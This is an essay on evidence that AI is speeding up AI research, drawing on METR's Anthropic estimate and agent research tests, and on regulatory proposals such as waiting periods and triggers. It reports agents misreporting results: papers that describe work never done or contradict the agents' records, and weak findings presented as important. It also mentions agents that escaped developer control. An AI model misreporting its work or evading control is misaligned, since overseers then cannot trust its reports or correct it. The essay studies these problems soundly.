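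Anthropic also reports how well its models do on internal tests. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. In another test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures.

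The 52-fold result doesn't mean Anthropic can train models 52 times faster. Test code may have a lot of room for improvement, while engineers have usually spent years tuning the code for a real training run. AlphaEvolve's faster chip code, for example, cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

By August, Claude was completing 26% of research and development work with only high-level supervision. This measure is more informative because it covers more than coding, but it still depends on how Anthropic divides work into tasks and what it counts as high-level supervision. Measuring a speed-up requires comparing what people achieve with AI to what the same people would have achieved without it, and none of these counts includes that comparison.

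### What people report and what a trial found

Staff can estimate how much AI speeds up their work, but only by guessing. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, the model it declined to release in April. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including their meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally putting the gain at about twelvefold.

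A 2025 experiment by METR gives a good reason to distrust such guesses. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers had expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

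The models in that trial are long out of date, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about AI research today. The trial is still relevant because the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed even though they were assessing their own work just after finishing it. A researcher who now reports a twelvefold gain is making the same kind of judgment about work that is harder to time.

In February, METR (2026) published newer results from a study of AI tools available in late 2025. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, or about 1.2 times as fast, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

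METR nevertheless thinks AI was probably speeding up open-source developers by then. The trial could only measure people who were willing to do some of their tasks without AI, and the people who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse. Such trials therefore become harder to run as AI becomes more useful. METR warns that the true speed-up could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from its data. The results come from open-source projects, so they don't establish how much researchers at a frontier developer gain from better models.

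Surveys can also understate how significant AI is. In February, Anthropic cited a survey of its staff when it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found in May that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was a problem. METR also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, as well as other evidence that could give earlier warning.

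METR also criticized the argument itself, because Anthropic had asked whether the model could fully automate research and overlooked the possibility that research might speed up a great deal before then. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case also relied on internal research tests and on monitoring for signs of acceleration, neither of which it had published.

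### METR's estimate for Anthropic

If a company's research is going faster, its models should be improving faster. Epoch AI looked for this in public data and found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, but had too little early data to be confident. The results don't show whether the acceleration came from AI doing research or from something else, such as better training methods that people had devised.

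METR's November assessment of Anthropic addressed the size and cause of the acceleration. The evaluators interviewed staff and examined training data, staff numbers, AI use and employee surveys. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic commissioned the study. METR says it took no payment for it. METR used Anthropic's free tokens mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny. METR says on its website that several AI companies, including Anthropic, have provided access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering, so it relies on companies it evaluates for some of its resources.

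The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale and adjusts for how hard each benchmark is. This allows comparisons between models released years apart, even if the older one fails almost every hard test and the newer one passes almost every easy test. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

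Mowshowitz writes that adding the latest unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

The confidence interval reflects uncertainty within one method of analysis. When METR tried other reasonable methods, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

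METR's overall judgment was that the pace had roughly doubled, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought a doubling was likely.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7, or to about 1.3 using the lower estimate of 1.4.

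AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it concerns well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely benchmark scores on these tasks track wider abilities. The true acceleration could also be smaller if progress was unusually slow in the baseline period. If Anthropic's normal pace was 25% faster than its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, the increase would be about 1.5-fold instead of 1.9-fold. Further progress is also becoming hard to see because the best models now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks.

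Some of Anthropic's other figures are also close to two. Using the private version of the August risk report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

These figures do not independently confirm METR's estimate, since all of them rely on Anthropic's data. But they suggest that many outsiders had expected too small a speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who considers a rapid intelligence explosion likely, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

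### How much faster researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra estimated how much more. She treats a model's capability as the product of two things: the compute used to train it and the efficiency of the software. Their growth rates therefore add up. Suppose compute normally provides a third of the growth and software provides two-thirds. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast for total progress to double:

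1/3 + (2/3 × 2.5) = 2

If compute and software normally contribute equally, software has to improve three times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so with a fixed supply of compute, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She then raises her estimate of the labour needed to about tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

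Cotra finds it striking how close this is to the twelvefold gain that staff report. The match is weak evidence, though, because staff can badly misjudge their own speed and her result would change considerably under other assumptions. For example, if labour mattered more than experiments, a much smaller gain could explain the same acceleration.

Both sides can use Cotra's result. A tenfold gain would mean that AI already helps researchers far more than most sceptics believe. But it would also mean that making researchers ten times faster had only doubled the rate of progress, roughly as people who expect bottlenecks would predict. Cotra adds that AI's contribution would have to keep growing to maintain the doubled rate, because ideas get harder to find.

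### Google DeepMind's contrary report

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own research, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

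Six weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement (RSI) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term loosely to mean AI helping to build its successors. AI could have contributed a lot to Gemini without making it improve faster than before, for example if the remaining problems were also getting harder. He may also have been referring to work done after the October report.

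Google's October report is the best public evidence that a frontier developer can automate most of its coding without noticeably speeding up its progress. It doesn't refute METR's estimate, because Google and Anthropic may have automated different work and each uses its own index. Anthropic may also have accelerated more than its rivals, which would fit the lower estimate of 1.4 that METR got when it included all developers. An outside evaluator would need similar access to Google's data to check this.

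### Whether agents can do open-ended research

METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". How much AI can speed up research depends partly on whether agents become able to do this work on their own. Tests of research ability don't measure speed-up, but they can show which parts of the work still need people.

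Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's best-known measure of ability, the time horizon. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A model with a time horizon of eight hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours, though the model might finish in minutes. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the horizon had been doubling every four months and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. To keep up, METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than those in its original set.

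Models did much worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, an ordinary part of AI research, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, one of the sceptics, said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the most realistic test so far, which was designed to avoid the weaknesses of the two usual methods. In most tests, agents try to improve their score on a fixed measure, and they have beaten human experts at some of these tasks, such as making a small language model train faster. But these tests don't measure whether agents can choose what to study or recognise that an approach has failed. The other method is to submit AI-generated papers to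 a conference, where acceptance depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. One system, the AI Scientist-v2, submitted three papers to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

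Kirgis and colleagues instead took the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public, so that an AI agent couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 of model credit, additional computing credit and full internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

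| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Both overall scores were clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their initial ideas closely resembled the original authors' ideas. But they tested these ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterward.

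The agents also used their resources badly. Each finished with hours to spare and more than half of its $3,000 unspent, even though its paper did not meet its own standard for success. The AI reviewers the agents consulted never recommended accepting either paper over dozens of rounds of revision. They identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers also exceeded the length limit.

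A different setup might have produced better papers, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own coding software, and they found nearly all the same failures. The study is still very small. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, but they gave such low scores that a slight bias probably would not have changed the outcome.

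This result is compatible with METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic. The agents failed when they had to run a whole project themselves, but they could do all of a project's engineering. A researcher who chose the question and noticed when an approach was failing could still finish much sooner with the agents' help.

Kirgis and colleagues planned a larger round of tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. In October, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, ran a similar test on nine agents, including some running on newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They asked the agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, mostly in other sciences such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, with a few on machine learning for science. A scientist behind each original paper proposed the follow-up and listed the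 conditions it had to meet. The agents could read these conditions before they started and had no time limit.

None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. Most often, these papers described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. No other agent passed it. As in the NeurIPS test, the agents checked their own work too leniently and were slow to abandon failing approaches.

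The standard was strict, since a paper could fail for missing a single condition. GPT-6 Astra also graded all the papers, including its own, so its lead over the other models may partly reflect the choice of grader. Still, the gap between Astra and most of the others suggests that at least honesty in reporting results can improve quickly. Neither test included the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November, so nobody yet knows whether they have the same weaknesses.

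### Whether the acceleration compounds

There is now good evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster on well-specified tasks since October 2025, and that AI is a large part of the reason. The size of the increase is uncertain, and Google's report is a reason not to assume that every frontier developer has seen a similar one.

The evidence does not show that the acceleration compounds, with each gain in research speed leading to another. METR's estimate compares one year with an earlier period, and very different patterns could produce the same average. If progress doubled in speed in October 2025 and then stayed at that rate, each of the next two 12-month periods would bring two years of progress at the old pace. If the rate instead started at its old level and grew by the same percentage every month, it would have to reach about 3.5 times that level after 12 months to bring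 two years of progress in that time. If it kept growing like that, the next 12 months would bring about seven years of progress.

Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She thinks it is reasonable to expect better models to speed up researchers further. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to more acceleration over the next year, which makes compounding more plausible. But METR has not measured compounding, and a bottleneck might appear only once research is moving faster.

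Benjamin Todd has used Anthropic's internal data to extrapolate the share of work that Claude leads. His forecast, quoted by Mowshowitz, is that Claude will lead research at the company by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Even if he is right about who will do the work, the supply of compute for experiments could still limit progress.

Regular index scores that included unreleased models would help to distinguish a single jump in the rate of progress from compounding. Compounding would look unlikely if the rate settled at about twice its old level during 2027, but would be hard to deny if it rose from two to three and then to five times the old level while training compute grew no faster than before. But the benchmarks would have to be difficult enough to show the progress, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant abilities are getting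 harder to measure.

Developers would also need to show how much of the progress came from software, and how much labour and compute they had spent to get it. These figures would allow a much better estimate of r, the returns to research effort.

A developer could test the feedback loop more directly by randomly giving some of its research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then comparing how much they improved the company's software over several months. If the newer model made little difference, the loop would be weak. But the company would have to accept slower work from some teams, and it would be hard to stop the teams from sharing discoveries.

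Outsiders can also contribute by repeating the NeurIPS test with each new generation of models. If agents began to write papers that the original authors would accept, AI would be able to do one of the main things that AI research still needs people for. Each test takes a few thousand dollars and a researcher with an unpublished paper, and does not require any company to share its data.

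## How much proof a rule should need

Better measurements would narrow the dispute but not end it, because people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about which mistake would be worse. Suppose two legislators read the same studies and both put the chance of a catastrophe from AI research automation at 5%. One votes for a slowdown because a 5% chance of disaster seems intolerable. The other votes against it because a slowdown would have a 95% chance of delaying new medicines for nothing.

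A government can restrict research that would have been harmless, or allow research that ends in disaster. If it demands more proof before acting, it will pass fewer needless rules but miss more real dangers.

### Restricting harmless research

Critics argue that the harm from needless rules includes lost lives. When Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Daniel Castro, the president of ITIF, replied that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Some supporters of regulation take this argument seriously. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

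About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI eventually led to medicines that prevented one death in a hundred, each year of delay would mean about 600,000 more deaths. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented, but even a modest rate would mean a very large number of deaths.

How much of this harm a rule would cause depends on what it stops. Biologists could keep using existing models during a pause in training new ones, and an AI company could move chips from building its next model to drug discovery. The 600,000 deaths would follow only if the cures depended on more advanced AI. Castro's objection is therefore stronger against the Sanders-Casar bill, which might restrict existing models too, than against a slowdown at a few companies.

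A mistaken rule can also last a long time. Winter and Bullock (2026) warn in *Radical Optionality* that regulation tends to be difficult and costly to change later. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to address home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. Winter and Bullock also write that barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that nuclear plants would have prevented.

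Legislators can give a rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they vote to renew it. This works well when nobody defends the rule, but less well if companies that have already paid to comply come to value the protection it gives them against newcomers.

Critics also object to basing policy on guessed probabilities. There are no past intelligence explosions from which to estimate the risk, as insurers do with records of house fires. The nearest equivalent to testing a bridge's steel to estimate its chance of failure is the growth model, but estimates of r fall on either side of 1 depending on how economists treat compute. That leaves expert opinion, and experts disagree widely. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, adds that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecast, and that exaggerating the timing or severity of risks is itself harmful.

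### Waiting for proof

Supporters answer that proof could come too late to be useful. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, and New York's law takes effect nine months after the governor signed its final version. A legislature that waited for a similar study and then matched New York's timetable would need about a year to put a rule into effect, even if it wrote and passed the law immediately. At the current pace, software efficiency would grow about sixfold in that time, or more if research were accelerating.

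Winter and Bullock add that governments need years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and design lawful powers, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. They also think people are bad at anticipating exponential growth. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that growth in solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year.

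Demands for evidence can also be a delaying tactic. Tobacco companies called for more research into whether smoking caused cancer long after the link was clear. In 1969 an executive at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a memo that doubt was the industry's product. An AI company that hid its figures and then called the danger unproven would be doing something similar. But the tobacco companies' dishonesty is not evidence that independent sceptics of an intelligence explosion are wrong.

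Supporters of a slowdown can argue every year that next year will be too late, and no uneventful year will prove them wrong. They could answer this objection by saying now which results would change their minds. For example, they might agree to drop their case if progress at frontier developers did not accelerate further during 2027.

Another way to avoid forecasting is to rely on the courts, which make companies pay for harm after it happens. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that liability is not enough. He wants new regulation on top of existing law, and thinks that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued. Liability is weakest against the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it is worth and no payment can compensate people who have died.

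### The break-even probability

A simple sum shows how the two mistakes trade off. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a rule, and H the harm the rule would prevent if the danger is real. The rule is worth its cost when

p > C / H

H is only the harm that the rule would prevent, so an ineffective rule has a small H however great the danger.

The following figures are invented. Suppose a reporting rule costs companies and the government $50 million, and its early warning would prevent $100 billion of harm if the danger is real. The rule breaks even if there is a 0.05% chance that the danger is real. Suppose a ban costs $2 trillion in lost medicine, science and growth, and would prevent $10 trillion of harm. The ban breaks even at 20%. If developers abroad continued anyway, so that the ban prevented only a quarter of that harm, it would break even at 80%.

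This partly answers the complaint about guesswork, because people only have to judge whether p is above the break-even point, not know it exactly. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely might still put the chance above one in 2,000 and accept reporting, while many people who fear AI would hesitate to put it above 80%. A legislator who declines to estimate p but rejects the reporting rule as too expensive is still in effect assuming that p is below one in 2,000. But C and H are also guesses, and an advocate can get almost any answer by choosing them carefully.

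The method becomes useless if the harm has no limit. Some scholars treat extinction as an infinite harm. As H grows, C / H shrinks towards zero, so any probability above zero justifies a rule at any finite cost. A one-in-a-trillion chance would justify banning AI research, or anything else that someone could imagine ending the world. Winter and Bullock reply that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a global pandemic. Banning it could then have an infinite cost too, and comparing one infinity with another gives no answer.

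Putting a finite price on extinction helps only a little. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, the loss is $80 quadrillion, and a $2 trillion ban that was certain to prevent it would break even if the chance of extinction without the ban were one in 40,000. Nobody can say whether an unprecedented danger is more or less likely than that. This calculation is most useful for rules so cheap that people with very different estimates of the risk would all accept them.

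### Five measures and four objections

The objections are much stronger against some of the measures that supporters have proposed than against others. The table shows how strongly each objection counts against each measure. The ratings are for versions of the first four measures that apply only to companies that spend heavily on AI research, and for a ban that resembles the Sanders-Casar bill.

| Measure | An explosion is unproven | The rule would catch ordinary tools and open research | The rule would serve AI companies | The rule would intrude on research and trade secrets |
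|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Weak: reports would supply the missing evidence | Weak: a company covered by mistake loses a few days to paperwork | Weak: checked figures can expose exaggeration | Moderate: research continues, but a leak could reveal methods |
| Security rules | Weak: a stolen or escaped model is dangerous at any pace | Moderate: a developer can't lock up a model and also publish it | Moderate: the richest companies can most easily afford them | Weak: good security protects secrets |
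| Outside testing before internal use | Weak: agents have already escaped a developer's control | Weak: students and small laboratories fall below the threshold | Moderate: fixed costs weigh most on firms just above it | Moderate: testers see secrets and hold up some experiments |
| Slowdown with a trigger | Moderate: it relies on a forecast, but restricts little until acceleration appears | Moderate: ordinary products may share staff and chips with the research | Strong: it could preserve the leaders' positions | Strong: it limits experiments and needs sensitive figures all the time |
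| Ban | Strong: the full cost starts before anyone has shown acceleration | Strong: a student and a frontier developer may use the same model | Moderate: the leaders lose most, though some may keep selling older models | Strong on research, weak on secrets: it stops experiments but needs few figures |

Some of these ratings depend on details that a legislature could change. Security rules would be harmless to open research if they covered only models that a company had chosen to keep private. The rating would rise to strong if the rules required every capable model to stay on isolated networks, because that would end the release of open-weight models. Outside testing would serve the leading companies less if the government paid the testers than if the companies chose and paid them.

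A slowdown is milder than a ban, but it can require more intrusive supervision. An inspector enforcing a ban mainly has to find out whether forbidden research is happening, while one enforcing a slowdown has to know how fast the research is going and why. Companies want to hide that information most, so trade secrets are a greater problem for a slowdown.

The slowdown's rating in the AI companies column applies only if every large developer is treated equally. The rating would be lower if the slowdown restricted only the company with the most capable model, so the leading companies would have good reason to lobby for equal treatment.

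### Preparing to regulate

Several proposals try to avoid both mistakes by preparing for restrictions without imposing them yet. Many of their backers call this "pacing", though Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what the word means in practice. He warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a good one first. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when developers create AI above a specified capability level. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would instead pace particular research activities.

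Under the institute's plan, experts would first identify which kinds of AI research automation are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to other work, such as applying existing AI to new problems, making models safer or improving society's defences. The institute does not think today's automation justifies this step. It adds that AI could still improve much faster under such a policy than it does now.

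Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the institute write in a shorter essay that some people disagree about pacing only because they disagree about how far automation will go, so a concrete threshold might let them compromise. A sceptic who expects no company to reach the threshold gives up very little by agreeing to it. This works only if the sceptic trusts the measurement, since a false alarm would impose the slowdown that the sceptic opposes.

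For now, the institute recommends 23 measures that it thinks pass five tests. A measure should address only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worth having even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It should also not penalise the most cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. One measure would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year. Others would fund defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and the country could use these defences whatever happens to AI research.

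The plan is weaker on information, because the institute wants companies to publish figures on their automation and progress but recommends legal duties only for other matters, such as managing risks and reporting incidents. A company could therefore withhold the figures that would show whether it had crossed a threshold.

Winter and Bullock reach similar conclusions through a different argument. They define radical optionality as avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's ability to regulate well if that becomes necessary. They would start with reporting, publication duties and whistleblower protections, then add independent audits. They write that an abandoned Biden-era federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. They also want agencies to define which companies the law covers, because an agency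 can update a definition faster than a legislature can. For example, the $100 million cost threshold in California's S.B. 1047 would have been out of date within months, because the Chinese company DeepSeek spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model.

The word "radical" refers to money. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on preparation, and argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted could still be worth a thousand times its cost. This comes close to the infinite-harm argument that they criticise, since in both a vast stake outweighs a small probability. Their defence is that wasted money does much less damage than a mistaken ban. But preparation carries risks besides wasted money. They concede that agencies are less accountable to voters than legislatures are, and an agency with broad powers and a large staff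 may look for reasons to use them.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei would go further and start restricting research soon. His outline for a federal law combines risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside companies, a speed limit and wider pacing. The speed limit is meant to prevent "full RSI", in which models build their successors in a long chain that people neither take part in nor understand. Lifland quotes Amodei as saying that AI has helped with mundane parts of research for years, so the law needs a principled line between that help and full RSI.

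Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, before a new model could help improve the next one. He compares this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits because a fixed wait has more effect as research speeds up. If a company finished a better model once a year, a 60-day wait would leave it about ten months to use each model for research before the next arrived. If it finished one every three months, it would have only about one month. If each model had to help build the next, there could be at most about six generations a year, however short the training runs became.

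The delay might still be small. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers kept working with the previous model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it provided an extra year or two. In these results, longer waits produced less delay per day of waiting, so even a one-year delay would probably require a wait of at least six months.

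Lifland used the same model, so his results are not independent. He estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, assuming the wait applied to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving in many small steps. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China.

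The wait could be useful even if it barely delayed superintelligence. Evaluators would have two or three months to test a model before it could influence its successor. That would help even without an intelligence explosion, provided the tests were good enough to find a serious fault and someone had the power to extend the wait if they found one.

When the economics blogger Noah Smith published Fist and Khan's essay, he wrote that slower development could buy time for other precautions, such as better security around biological laboratories. But ten days before Amodei proposed the waiting period, Smith (2026) asked in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* whether the debate about RSI and pacing was the right one to have, and said he increasingly doubted it. One reason for doubt is his fear of engineered viruses. He thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will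 kill most people within a decade or two by designing them, and that it may not matter much whether a person or a rogue agent releases them. AI can already design viruses not found in nature, so a speed limit on self-improvement would leave much of that danger in place.

### What a trigger would have to measure

A trigger leaves a slowdown's break-even probability where it was, but lets a government wait until the danger looks more likely. Take the invented figures again, with a slowdown that costs $2 trillion and would prevent $10 trillion of harm. It breaks even at 20%, so at a 5% chance of danger it isn't worth imposing. Suppose a trigger would fire 80% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it were not. Once it fired, the chance that the danger was real would be

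(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 46%

and the slowdown would be worth its cost. If the trigger gave false alarms 20% of the time, the chance would be only about 17%, and the slowdown would not be worth it. A trigger that fired late would also leave less harm to prevent, which would raise the break-even point.

To measure speed, a regulator would need regular scores for a company's best models and evidence of how much of any acceleration came from AI and how much from extra compute. METR saw such evidence only with Anthropic's permission, and a rule's trigger could not depend on permission that a company could withdraw.

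A rule could also depend on how much control people still have. In a September post, Narayanan wrote that closed-loop recursive self-improvement (RSI) is arguably a more important and more tractable target for regulation than compute, superintelligence or harm, though he doubts that RSI would lead to superintelligence. He expects that even if AI completes every task, people will keep doing the work that connects one task to the next, and he thinks their involvement keeps the process under control. On this view, the share of automated tasks would be a poor trigger for a rule, since it could reach 100% with people still in charge. A regulator would do better to record how often people review or reject what agents propose, and whether agents can start a training run without approval. The Institute for Progress suggests tracking human review for each type of task, and comparing how much compute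 goes to experiments designed by AI and to those designed by people.

A company might double its pace of research while its staff still understood every important decision, or it might lose track of its AI agents while progress stayed slow. A rule that applied only when there was both faster research and a loss of control would therefore miss some dangers, while a rule that applied when there was either would raise more false alarms. Legislators could require an outside inspection if either warning sign appeared and a slowdown if both did.

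The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill from June 2026, already has a simple trigger for reporting. According to the institute, it would require a report on an internal model that, without prompting, had shown it could "materially accelerate or automate" advanced AI research. The wording is nearly as loose as the Senate ban's, but a company that misread it would only file an unnecessary report, while misreading the ban could lead to prison.

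Somebody also has to decide when a trigger has been met. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. Crossing the institute's thresholds would only lead the government to consider a response, which leaves time to catch a false alarm but also gives companies time to lobby. A duty to respond automatically would be faster and harder to influence, but it would need an equally clear condition for ending, because a slowdown that ended only when Congress voted to lift it could easily outlast the danger.
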